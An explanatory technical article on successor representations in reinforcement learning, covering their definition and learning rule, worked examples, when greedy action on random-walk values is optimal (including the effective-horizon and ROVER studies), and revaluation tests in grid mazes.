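# Successor Representations as World Models: Planning, Inspection and the Limits of Random-Walk Occupancy

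## What is a successor representation, and how does an agent learn one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. A successor representation (SR) is a table of predictions that the agent can learn. For each state the agent may be in, the table lists how many times the agent can expect to visit every state from then on, with later visits counting for less. Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993) introduced the idea. Neuroscientists have since used it as a theory of how the brain maps space, and machine-learning researchers use it to build agents that cope with changing goals.

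Anyone who oversees a trained agent has a practical reason to care about such tables. An agent that plans by comparing possible futures before it acts must have learned something about how its surroundings behave, and the overseer would like to know what form that knowledge takes and whether a person could check it. It is usually called a "world model", but definitions of the term vary. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict actions along with observations, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. An SR fits that definition. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a narrower definition, in which a world model approximates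 the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The broad definition suits an overseer better, because an agent can predict the consequences of its actions without storing a step-by-step simulator.

An agent may contain the information for a world model even if nobody designed it to use one. Richens and colleagues considered agents that can carry out sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a chance of success never below (1 − δ) times the best achievable. They could recover the probability P of any transition in such an agent's environment from its choices, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a transition with P = 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0) with n = 51, the bound is 0.1. Their procedure gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways, and infers from its choice which way is more likely to succeed. *General Agents Contain World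 Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random, though the reconstruction is less accurate. Both results concern what an outsider can work out from behaviour. They don't establish how the agent itself stores the information, which largely determines how easily a person can read it.

### A maze, a policy and a value

A small maze can illustrate the basic terms. It has a few dozen square cells, with walls between some of them and food in one. The agent's state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are the moves up, down, left and right. Each state has a reward, which is 1 for the cell with the food and 0 for the rest. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the random-walk policy gives every available action equal probability.

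The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and then follows the policy. A greedy choice is the action with the highest estimated value.

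*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the effect of γ with a line of cells, a goal at one end and an agent that acts optimally. With γ = 0, only the move that enters the goal has any value. With γ = 1, which is not allowed, every move would have the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values would not help it choose a move. With γ = 0.9, the values shrink with distance from the goal and so favour the shortest route.

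### What the agent could store

The leanest design stores values and nothing about what leads where. Researchers call this model-free learning. The agent can acquire the values by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves a long-run prediction toward the next observation plus the discounted next prediction. After a step from s to s′, the agent sets

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) ],

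where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. This is cheap, and acting on the result is cheap too. But if somebody moves the food, the stored values are out of date, and the agent has to wander through the maze again, probably many times, to correct them. Nor does a value tell an inspector much. A 0.3 in some cell may stand for a modest reward nearby or a large one far away.

A one-step model predicts the next state for each state and action. An agent with such a model and a separate record of the rewards can work out values when it needs them, either by searching forward through possible sequences of moves or by sweeping over all the states. When the food moves, the agent updates its record of the rewards and computes the values again. Each entry in the model is also easy to check, for example by putting the agent in a cell, making it go left and seeing where it ends up. The drawback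 is the amount of computation needed to work out values. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) examines value iteration, a standard method for finding the best values from a model, and gives the computation for one sweep as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For four actions and a hundred cells, that is about 40,000 operations, and the method needs many sweeps. Murphy also notes that, in search, small errors in a one-step model compound as the agent chains its predictions together.

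The SR falls between these designs. Carvalho and colleagues distinguish a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer nearly any question about the future, from a predictive representation, which stores ready-made answers to only certain questions. The SR is a predictive representation that stores how much time the agent will spend in each place if it behaves in a particular way.

### The definition and its closed form

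Write M(s, s′) for the entry of the table in row s and column s′. It is the occupancy of s′, meaning the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits discounted, for an agent that starts in s and follows a fixed policy:

M(s, s′) = E[ 1{s₀ = s′} + γ·1{s₁ = s′} + γ²·1{s₂ = s′} + … | s₀ = s ].

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E stands for the average over everything that may happen. The starting moment counts as a visit, so every diagonal entry is at least 1. (Murphy and Carvalho and colleagues start counting one step later, which gives slightly different matrices.)

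The policy enters through the transition matrix T. Its entry T(s, u) is the probability that an agent in s will be in u one step later, averaged over the actions the policy might pick. Visits to s′ divide into the one happening now, if the agent is in s′ already, and those that will follow from wherever it goes next. The latter all lie one step further off and so carry an extra factor γ:

M(s, s′) = 1{s = s′} + γ Σᵤ T(s, u) M(u, s′).

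In matrix form, with I for the identity matrix, this is M = I + γTM. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γT)M = I, and therefore

M = (I − γT)⁻¹.

The inverse (I − γT)⁻¹ exists because γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γT + γ²T² + …, where Tᵗ holds the probabilities of being in each state after t steps. M therefore adds up the probabilities of being in each state at every time step, discounted by γ per step. Each row of M sums to 1/(1 − γ) because the probabilities at each step sum to 1.

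Getting from occupancy to value takes one multiplication. The agent collects r(s′) whenever it visits s′, so its expected discounted reward from s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′), or V = Mr,

with the sum running over all states s′ and r standing for the column of rewards. M depends on the policy and the environment, and r on the goal, which is why an agent can swap one goal for another and keep the table.

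Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, points out that the same matrix underlies the version of Google's PageRank that ranks pages relative to a chosen starting page. That algorithm models a surfer who follows random links but has a fixed chance at each step of jumping back to the start. If the surfer follows a link with probability γ, the share of time spent on each page is given by the starting page's row of M, multiplied by 1 − γ.

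### Learning the table step by step

An agent in an unfamiliar maze does not know T and has nothing to invert. It can learn M directly, by the method it would use for values. After each step from s to s′ it updates every entry in the row for s, with j running over all the states:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η [ 1{s = j} + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j) ].

The term 1{s = j} is 1 when the agent is in state j and 0 otherwise. It replaces the reward in the rule for values, so this rule doesn't use reward at all. The next term, γM(s′, j), is the agent's current prediction of visits to j from its new state, discounted by one step. The sum of these terms is a slightly better-informed estimate than the old entry because it includes one step of real experience. Subtracting the old entry from this sum gives the error, and η is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in one update.

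Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2023) observe in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* that each column j of M is in effect the value function for an imaginary reward of 1 in state j. The standard guarantee for tabular TD learning therefore applies, and the entries converge on the true occupancies as long as the agent keeps visiting every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The policy affects the updates only through the steps the agent takes, so the table describes whatever behaviour produced the data.

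### A corridor with three cells

An example is a corridor with a left end, a middle and a right end. An agent at either end can only move to the middle. From the middle, the random-walk policy goes to each end with probability 1/2. The table below gives M for γ = 0.5. The upper half is for this policy, and the lower half is for an agent that goes right from the middle with probability 0.9.

| Policy in the middle | Starting cell | Left | Middle | Right |
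|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left 1/2, right 1/2 | Left | 1.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| | Middle | 0.333 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| | Right | 0.167 | 0.667 | 1.167 |
| Left 1/10, right 9/10 | Left | 1.033 | 0.667 | 0.300 |
| | Middle | 0.067 | 1.333 | 0.600 |
| | Right | 0.033 | 0.667 | 1.300 |

We can check one entry by hand. An agent that starts in the middle returns there every two steps, whichever way it turns, so with γ = 0.5 its discounted occupancy of the middle is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or about 1.333. Every row sums to 1/(1 − γ) = 2, as it should.

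The agent's estimates approach these numbers gradually. Suppose the table starts out filled with zeros, η is 0.5, and the agent goes from the middle to the right end, back to the middle, and to the right end again. The first step changes the middle's row to (0, 0.5, 0). The entry under "right" is still zero, even though the agent just moved there, because the right end's own row was empty when the agent used it for the update. The second step changes the right end's row to (0, 0.125, 0.5). On the third step, the middle's row picks up half of the right end's discounted row and becomes (0, 0.781, 0.125). The left end's row stays at zero until the agent goes there.

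If there is a reward of 1 at the right end, r = (0, 0, 1). With the random-walk table, V = Mr is the last column of M, which is 0.167 at the left end, 0.333 in the middle and 1.167 at the right end. An agent in the middle that compares its two neighbours will go right. If the reward moves to the left end, r becomes (1, 0, 0), the values become 1.167, 0.333 and 0.167, and the agent goes left. It changes direction without taking any further steps in the corridor or altering M, whereas a model-free agent would still go right.

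This assumes that the agent knows which action leads to which neighbour, but a table of states alone does not contain that information. The usual remedy is a larger table, M(s, a, s′), with a separate row for each first action in each state. The agent can then compute Q(s, a) for any reward in the same way.

The lower half of the table shows that the SR depends on the agent's policy as well as on the corridor. In the same corridor, an agent in the middle that prefers the right has an occupancy of 0.067 for the left end, a fifth of the random-walk figure. If the reward is at the left end, the middle's value under this table is also 0.067, though an agent that always turned left would collect 0.667 from there. The value of 0.067 is correct for an agent that keeps preferring the right, but it is a poor guide for one that is about to change its policy.

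The effect is larger in larger mazes. In a grid maze, Carvalho and colleagues report an occupancy of 5.97 for a cell next to the agent under a random policy, where the agent wanders around its starting point, and 1.0 under the optimal policy, where it passes through the cell once. For a more distant cell on the way to the goal, the occupancy is 0.16 under the random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one. Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, treat this dependence on the policy as a main obstacle to reusing the SR, because an agent's old predictions become obsolete when it learns to pursue a new goal.

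A person who knows the policy can check such a table by starting the agent in the middle, letting it follow the policy many times, and tallying the discounted visits. Without the policy, a low number under "left" might mean a wall, or only a habit of turning right. Carvalho and colleagues describe the SR as discarding information about individual transitions, which is fair for a single row. But a person can recover the transitions from a complete and exact table, because T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. They can't recover which action produced which transition, since T averages over the actions, so a one-step model is more useful for inspecting the effects of actions.

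### Why the random walk became the usual case

Dayan proposed the SR in 1993 mainly to help agents generalise, rather than to let them swap rewards. An agent should apply what it learns about one state to similar states, and Dayan counted states as similar when similar states follow them. Distance on the floor plan is a poor measure of this similarity, because two cells on opposite sides of a wall may touch and still be a long walk apart, so their rows in M will differ.

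An earlier conference paper by Dayan, *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, contains the same reasoning and some early evidence about which policy to use. Its agent had to find a goal on a grid with a barrier across it. Dayan sped up learning by adding units that predicted discounted future visits to each cell, and feeding their output to the part of the system that learned values and actions. The units could also learn before there was any goal, much as rats learn the layout of a maze while wandering through it without food, and Dayan tried this with 6,000 steps of unrewarded exploration. While the agent still moved at random, the predictions from a given cell formed a smooth hump that fell away in all directions and broke off at the barrier. After 2,000 rewarded iterations, the agent was reaching the goal by nearly the best route, but only cells on that route had kept their predictions,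 and the rest were heading for zero. Dayan called this "a severe limitation", because the agent lost its knowledge of the layout and, with it, almost all the benefit of the units.

A map learned from random exploration avoids that collapse and is easy to arrange. Machado and colleagues call uniformly random actions an obvious first choice for an agent that has yet to learn anything, and *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) still uses random exploration as its example of how to gather the data. For a given γ, the resulting table, called the random-walk occupancy, depends only on the environment's layout and the set of actions, so it favours no particular goal. Neuroscientists adopted it for similar reasons. In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman compared columns of M with the activity of place cells, neurons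 that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. A random walk in an open room gave each cell a roughly symmetrical area of activity, as in the textbook picture of a place cell, whereas habitually travelling in one direction along a track skewed that area backwards, toward the places the animal had come from.

If the agent keeps applying the TD rule while it pursues a goal, the random-walk occupancies in its table will drift toward those of its new behavior, as happened on Dayan's grid. To preserve them, the agent has to stop updating the table or correct for the difference between its current behavior and a random walk.

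The random walk also depends on how the designer defines the actions, because it chooses each one with equal probability. If the agent in the corridor has two actions that move it left from the middle and one that moves it right, the random walk goes left two times in three. The middle's occupancy of the left end rises from 0.333 to 0.444 and its occupancy of the right end falls to 0.222, although the corridor is unchanged. The random walk also visits some regions less often than others. In a simulated pinball maze that Machado and colleagues discuss, an agent moving at random had trouble getting through the narrow passages, so a learned table is based on few visits to the regions beyond them.

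## When does acting on random-walk values find the best action?

Multiplying random-walk occupancies by the rewards gives random-walk values, which are correct for an agent that makes every later choice at random. An agent that chooses greedily by these values does not make its later choices at random. This mismatch is harmless in many environments, but in others it sends the agent the wrong way at the first step.

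### The average of later choices and the best of them

Suppose that action a in state s pays r(s, a) and always leads to the same next state s′, where the agent again has A actions. The random-walk value of the action is

Q_rand(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ/A) Σ Q_rand(s′, a′),

and its optimal value, for an agent that makes the best choice every time, is

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′).

The sum and the maximum both run over the actions a′ in s′. The formulas differ only in that the first averages over later choices and the second takes the best.

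Acting greedily on random-walk values can miss the best action even in a two-step tree. Suppose going right at the start gives a reward of 0.75 and ends the task, while going left gives no reward but leads to a junction where one branch gives 1 and the other gives 0. The task always ends within two steps, so γ can be 1. A random walk that has gone left takes the rewarded branch half the time, so left has a random-walk value of 0.5 and right has 0.75. A greedy agent therefore goes right, although it could get 1 by going left and then taking the rewarded branch.

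With the same rewards, random-walk values are never higher than optimal ones, because an average can't exceed a maximum. An equal gap for every action wouldn't change their ranking, but the gap is largest where a later mistake is easy to make and loses a lot of reward. If the junction has ten branches and only one leads to the reward of 1, the random-walk value of going left drops to 0.1. The agent will then go right for a reward of 0.11, even though it could be certain of getting 1 by going left and taking the correct branch.

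The policy improvement theorem guarantees that acting greedily on a policy's values is never worse than following the policy itself. In any state, the highest Q-value is at least as high as the average over the actions the policy might take. Choosing the best action once and then returning to the old policy is therefore at least as good as following the old policy throughout, and the same argument applies at every later state. In the tree, the greedy agent collects 0.75, compared with the random walk's average of 0.625. But a random walk is a weak baseline, and the greedy agent still misses the reward of 1.

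A second round of policy evaluation and improvement would fix this. The greedy policy always takes the rewarded branch at the junction, so left is worth 1 under that policy, and an agent that evaluates it and chooses greedily again will go left. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms repeat these two steps until the greedy choice no longer changes the policy, which is then optimal. An agent that acts on random-walk values stops after the first round.

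### How often one round is enough

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how often the first round is enough. They built a dataset called BRIDGE from 155 common test environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games, and 33 small grid worlds. All are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result. The researchers used a program to enumerate every state of each environment, up to tens of millions, which let them compute random-walk values exactly. They checked whether every policy that is greedy on those values, however it breaks ties, earns the highest possible total reward.

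Acting on random-walk values finds the best action in 104 of the 155 environments. Laidlaw and colleagues then gave PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for training neural networks, five million steps in each environment to find an optimal policy.

| Is greedy choice on random-walk values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

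Acting on random-walk values found the best action in 84% of the environments that PPO solved and in 40% of those it didn't. This property is clearly related to how hard an environment is for PPO, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for PPO to succeed.

The two-thirds figure also depends on the choice of environments. BRIDGE tasks last 10 to 200 steps, and BRIDGE uses shortened versions of some games to keep the tables manageable. A random walk has fewer chances to make mistakes in a short game, so the figure could well be lower for full-length games.

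### Looking a few steps ahead

An agent doesn't have to choose between averaging over all its later choices and maximising over all of them. It can take the maximum over the next few and use random-walk values only beyond that point. One step of value iteration does this for one more choice, by replacing each Q(s, a) with r(s, a) plus the highest Q-value in the next state. In the two-step tree, a single step raises the value of left from 0.5 to 1. (Another compromise is to charge the agent for departing from the random walk, which gives optimal plans for the problem with that charge included.)

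Laidlaw and colleagues write k for the number of actions the agent maximises over, including the one it is about to take. Acting greedily on plain random-walk values corresponds to k = 1, and the two-step tree needs k = 2. They found that a very small k is enough in nearly all of the BRIDGE environments. In environments where PPO succeeded but k = 1 was not enough, a few steps of lookahead were generally also enough.

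They also proved that no fixed amount of lookahead is enough for every task. Take a task with T steps and A actions per step, in which each sequence of actions leads to a different state. One complete sequence earns a reward of 1 at its last step, a different first action earns 3/4 immediately, and all other rewards are 0. After the correct first action, a random walk finishes the sequence with probability 1/A^(T−1), so the action's random-walk value is 1/A^(T−1). Each step of value iteration multiplies this value by A. After T−2 steps it is 1/A, which is at most 1/2, so the greedy choice is still the action that earns 3/4. The agent therefore needs T−1 steps of value iteration to choose correctly. With two actions and two steps, this is the tree from the start of this section. With four actions and ten steps, the correct first action has a random-walk value of 1/262,144 and needs nine steps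 of value iteration.

The discussion so far assumes exact values, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate them. If the 3/4 is removed from the last example, the random-walk value is 1/262,144 for the right first action and zero for the others, so choosing greedily is optimal. But an agent exploring at random would need hundreds of thousands of episodes to see one success. This may explain some of the 24 environments in which random-walk values were good enough and PPO still failed.

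The effective horizon, the paper's main theoretical idea, combines lookahead and estimation in one number. It is defined using an algorithm called GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy. At each step, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with random play in m separate episodes, averages the rewards, and commits to the first action of the best sequence. The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. GORP then needs T²·A^H steps of experience, whereas the worst case for any algorithm grows with A^T.

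H is about as long as the task when only one sequence of actions is rewarded. It is short when every correct action is rewarded, and it stays short if those rewards all come at the end, because random play after a good start still earns more than random play after a bad one. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2. GORP therefore needs at most about 180 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN (which trains a neural network to predict Q-values) both solved this task in under 1.5 million steps.

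Across BRIDGE, the effective horizon was better than earlier theoretical measures at predicting how much experience the neural-network algorithms needed. The rank correlation between its bound and the actual requirement was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.69 and 0.58 for the best earlier bound. The effective horizon also correctly predicted, 86% of the time, whether PPO would succeed at all. Longer tasks provide some evidence too, as GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven full-length Atari games, run in deterministic versions, and beat one of them in three more.

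The measure doesn't capture generalisation, the ability to carry over what works in one state to similar states, and it is hard to calculate without a full table of the environment. It is therefore more useful for explaining why an algorithm succeeded than for deciding in advance whether to rely on random-walk values in a new environment.

### When outcomes are uncertain

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with added randomness. In its version of BRIDGE, the environment has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An environment counted as approximately solved if a policy achieved at least 95% of the optimal return, measured from the lowest possible return. Acting greedily on random-walk values approximately solved more than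 half of the environments, and values of k between 2 and 5 added many more. This criterion is looser than the one behind the figure of 104, so the results don't show how much the randomness hurt performance.

GORP works poorly in such environments because it memorises a sequence of actions, which is no use to an agent that may end up somewhere unexpected. It solved only 26 of the 155. Its replacement, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the results of random play, applies up to four steps of approximate value iteration, and acts greedily. SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved 85% of the environments that both DQN and PPO solved, and none that both failed to solve.

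The researchers helped SQIRL by searching for the best k and m in each environment, and they present it as a tool for understanding rather than a practical rival to PPO. Its results still show that a neural network can learn random-walk values accurately enough to act on them in dozens of fairly complex environments. PPO's lead of 27 environments suggests that repeated improvement still has a lot to add.

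### One goal in a maze

A maze with a single goal seems ideal for random-walk values, because a random walk tends to reach the goal sooner from nearby cells. In *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, Chen and Paternain (2024) rely on this to produce training data without the well-trained or optimal policies that earlier methods needed. From a given state they try each action, follow it with random moves for a limited number of steps (the "trust horizon"), and label the state with the action that earned the most reward. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict those labels in unfamiliar environments. Their method beat the best earlier method by 135% on average when the model gathered its own experience in the new environment, and by 236% when it worked from a fixed set of data.

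They limit their claim to grids with a single goal and to bandit problems, which involve only one choice. Their proof for grids covers only the one-dimensional case, and in two dimensions the claim can fail. Suppose the start has two exits. The first leads to a cell next to the goal, but this cell also opens into a two-by-three-cell side room, through the middle of the room's long side. The second leads into an unbranched corridor that reaches the goal in four moves. The best route is through the first exit and takes two moves, but a random walk keeps wandering into the side room. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, the random-walk value is 0.857 for the cell next to the goal and 0.861 for the first cell of the corridor, so a greedy agent takes the longer route.

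With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.480 and 0.389, and the agent takes the shorter route. Heavier discounting helps because long detours into the side room then contribute little to either value. A short trust horizon has a similar effect. If the random walk gets only two moves after the first, it can reach the goal through the first exit but not through the corridor. However, both remedies leave the agent with almost no signal from distant goals.

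### Right-or-wrong answers in language models

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that exact random-walk values are sufficient for one kind of large language model training, even though random text is nearly always gibberish. The model writes out a solution to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answer. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or a piece of a word). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting.

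The possible texts form a tree, because each text can arise in only one way, by adding its last token to the text before it. The theorem states that in a finite deterministic tree with right-or-wrong rewards at the end, greedy choice on the random-walk values is optimal. The proof is short:

1. The random-walk value of a token is the probability that random text after it will end in a correct answer. This is above zero if at least one correct answer lies below that token in the tree, and zero if none does.
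2. If a correct answer is still reachable, at least one token has a value above zero, so the token with the highest value does too. After the greedy choice, a correct answer is therefore still reachable.
3. The same holds at every step. The text has a limited length, so the agent eventually arrives at a correct answer.

The proof depends only on whether a value is zero or positive. The greedy agent may well choose a branch with many correct answers over a branch with one, but this doesn't reduce its reward because all correct answers earn the same reward. The argument also works without a tree structure, when states can be reached in several ways, as long as the task ends after a fixed number of steps and the values account for the steps remaining. He et al. added cross-links to a small example tree and still got a success rate of 100%.

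The theorem fails when rewards are graded. In the two-step tree, for example, the greedy agent settles for a partial reward of 0.75. Discounting also breaks the theorem, because it makes a quick correct answer worth more than a slow one. He and colleagues extend their result to models that receive a score for each step of a solution, but only if the scores meet a strict condition. Whenever one action can still lead to a correct answer and another can't, every continuation of the first must have a higher total score than every continuation of the second, even when the first ends in failure. The two-step tree fails an analogous condition, since going left and then choosing badly earns less than going right.

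The theorem also fails when actions have random outcomes, even if all final rewards are 1 or 0. In the same tree, suppose going right leads to success with probability 0.75 and to failure otherwise. The random-walk values are still 0.5 for left and 0.75 for right, so the greedy agent goes right, even though it could guarantee success by going left.

This matters for models that use tools such as search engines, whose results may vary. He and colleagues argue that their theorem still applies because a search result is a fixed part of the text once the model receives it. But the model has to choose whether to search before it sees the result. If a search finds the answer three times out of four, and the model could instead work it out with certainty by taking the right next step, it faces the same choice as the agent in the gamble. The theorem would still hold if the same query always returned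 the same result. In an earlier version of the paper, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) conceded that the assumptions may not strictly hold with tool calls.

He and colleagues also tested their method in a small tree with randomness added. The agent spells three-letter strings from four letters, and four of the 64 strings are correct, one for each first letter. With a 25% chance at each step that a different letter appears, they report a success rate of 77%. This seems inconsistent with their description. Any first letter will do, but the second and third must both come out as intended, which happens at most 56% of the time (0.75²). In any case, the test would provide little evidence about the theorem, because the chance of a slip is the same for every letter and so gives the agent no reason to prefer a risky action to a safe one.

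### From the theorem to a training method

Exact random-walk values are infeasible to compute for a real language model. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one continuation of ten tokens is correct, random sampling will produce it on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. In Laidlaw et al.'s terms, acting greedily on the random-walk values is optimal here, but the effective horizon is nearly as long as the text. Because the exact values are infeasible, He et al. use an approximation called ROVER (Random Policy Valuation for Diverse Reasoning).

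ROVER also samples tokens instead of always taking the highest-valued one, which would find only one solution. It samples with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/ρ), so a larger ρ allows more variety. The expected loss from sampling vanishes as ρ approaches zero. All the main experiments used ρ = 1.

He and colleagues compared ROVER with established methods for training models on problems with checkable answers. One, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO, and REINFORCE++ is a related method. The results below are percentages of problems solved. The competition problems come from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, contests for strong secondary-school students.

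| Model | Test | Best competing method | ROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Seven benchmarks, one attempt | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Competition problems, one attempt | 14.4 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Competition problems, best of 256 attempts | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven benchmarks, one attempt | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500, average of five attempts | 59.0 | 67.8 |
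| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Questions answered with a search tool | 34.2 | 36.0 |

The last two rows compare ROVER only with GRPO. The gains are large on Qwen3-8B-Base, particularly over many attempts, where variety matters most. They are only about one point on the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, and He and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. ROVER's correct solutions were also more varied. A language model judge counted 6.8% more distinct strategies in them than in GRPO's, and 20.5% more than the average for the three established methods.

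### What ROVER computes

These gains would support random-walk values only if ROVER computed something close to them, and it departs from them in several ways. Training from scratch a separate network to predict Q-values would be expensive, so ROVER reads them off the language model itself:

Q(s, a) = ρ [ log π(a | s) − log π_old(a | s) ].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model in training gives to token a, and π_old is the copy of the model that wrote the current batch of answers. Training pushes each Q(s, a) toward the target

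r̃ + (1/V) Σ Q(s′, a′),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the sum runs over all of them, and r̃ is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that question.

The average over the vocabulary comes from the formula for random-walk values, but Q is now a change in log-probability, so the average measures how much closer the model's next-token probabilities have moved to uniform since the batch began. It does not directly measure the chance that random text would end in a correct answer. The average also raises the target for tokens that lead to points where the model's probabilities have become less concentrated on one continuation, which may be why ROVER preserves variety.

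ROVER also changes the reward term, applying r̃ to every token in an answer, whereas the theorem has a reward only at the end. Because the model generated the answer, r̃ reflects how well the model's own continuations do, which is usually far better than random ones would. After each batch, ROVER updates π_old and generates new answers with the updated model. It therefore repeatedly evaluates and improves a changing policy, although the theorem's appeal was that evaluating a fixed random policy once is enough.

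He et al. find that ROVER is close to GRPO. For small updates, the two methods push the model's probabilities in about the same direction if ROVER drops the average over the vocabulary and GRPO skips one normalisation step. When He et al. removed the average, the variety of the model's output collapsed, its answers became shorter, and its success over many attempts fell sharply. Performance was stable when they scaled the average by anything from 0.2 to 1, and worse at 5.

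The term is clearly useful, but this may be because it encourages variety rather than because it approximates a random-walk value. In one experiment, He and colleagues gave GRPO an explicit bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. On the competition problems, GRPO scored 9.4% without the bonus and 9.3% with it, while ROVER scored 11.1%. The bonus didn't reproduce ROVER's gain, but they tried only one strength, which raised entropy to 0.020, well short of ROVER's 0.055. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same entropy.

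### Easy environments and random-walk planners

The main result in BRIDGE is about environments, and it does not show that trained agents plan with random-walk values. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan come close to that conclusion when they write that modern algorithms "seem to boil down to not much more than" greedy choice on these values. But they computed the values from complete tables, without looking inside any network that PPO had trained. In an environment where greedy choice on these values is optimal, every optimal agent makes equally good choices, whatever it computes, so its choices alone do not show that it uses random-walk values.

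There is some reason to expect a connection early in training. PPO and DQN start by acting more or less at random, so their first value estimates describe something like a random walk. If those estimates already favor the best actions, the algorithms get a good start. After that, PPO estimates the values of its current policy, which becomes less and less random. PPO solved 15 environments where acting greedily on random-walk values wasn't reliably optimal. It must have learned something beyond those values there, except where lucky tie-breaking would have been enough.

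Some systems, such as GORP and SQIRL, compute random-walk values by design. *ProAct* (2026) describes a more recent one, a method for training language models to plan in games and other interactive tasks. Ideally, the language model would play on from a position many times to judge it, but a model with 4 billion parameters takes three to six seconds per move, so *ProAct* uses random moves instead. In the number puzzle 2048, this yields more than 1,000 continuations in under three seconds. According to the paper, the resulting values are theoretically worse than those of the model's own policy, but they are faster to compute and have low variance.

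If we don't know how an agent works, the informative tests are those in which averaging and maximising over later choices give different best actions. Suppose an agent has learned the rewards on each branch of the two-step tree but has never practised the choice. If it goes left at its first attempt, it isn't acting greedily on plain random-walk values. If it goes right, it might be using those values, but it might also discount the future heavily or have failed to learn that the junction contains a 1. Changing the reward on the right would help to tell these explanations apart. As that reward is lowered, an agent that plans with random-walk values and discounts very little should switch to the left below about 0.5, while an agent that maximises over its later choices should switch at nearly 1.

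## What happens when rewards or routes change after learning?

When a reward changes, as in the two-step tree, an agent has to use what it already knows to make a new plan. Psychologists have long tested animals on this kind of problem. They let a rat learn a maze, change one part of it, let the rat experience only that part, and then put it back at the start. If the rat takes the right route on its first attempt, it must have combined what it just learned with its older knowledge of the maze, because it hasn't travelled from the start to that part since the change.

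Three kinds of change serve as separate tests. Reward revaluation changes the reward in a place that the animal's usual choices already lead to. Transition revaluation changes which states follow which, for example by blocking a passage. Policy revaluation changes a reward in a way that also changes the best choice at a later junction. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers traditionally took success after a change in either rewards or transitions as a sign of model-based learning. A model-free agent should fail all three tests and a full planner should pass them all, but an SR can pass some and fail others.

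### Three tests in a grid maze

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) runs simulated agents through all three tests in mazes on a ten-by-ten grid. The basic agent, SR-TD, learns its table M by the TD rule and keeps separate weights for the rewards. It multiplies the table by the weights to get each cell's value, then moves towards the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

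The reward test copies Tolman's latent learning experiments, in which rats explored a maze without food and then found their way quickly once food appeared. The agent first takes 25,000 random steps, so M holds random-walk occupancies. A reward of 10 then appears in one cell. The experimenters put the agent directly into that cell 20 times to collect the reward, so it learns about the reward without walking there. Every row of M already has an entry for that cell, and the entry is larger for cells from which a random walk tends to arrive sooner. One multiplication therefore updates the values throughout the maze, and SR-TD can take the shortest route on its first attempt. An agent that stores only TD values can't, even with one step of lookahead, because the reward has changed only that cell's value.

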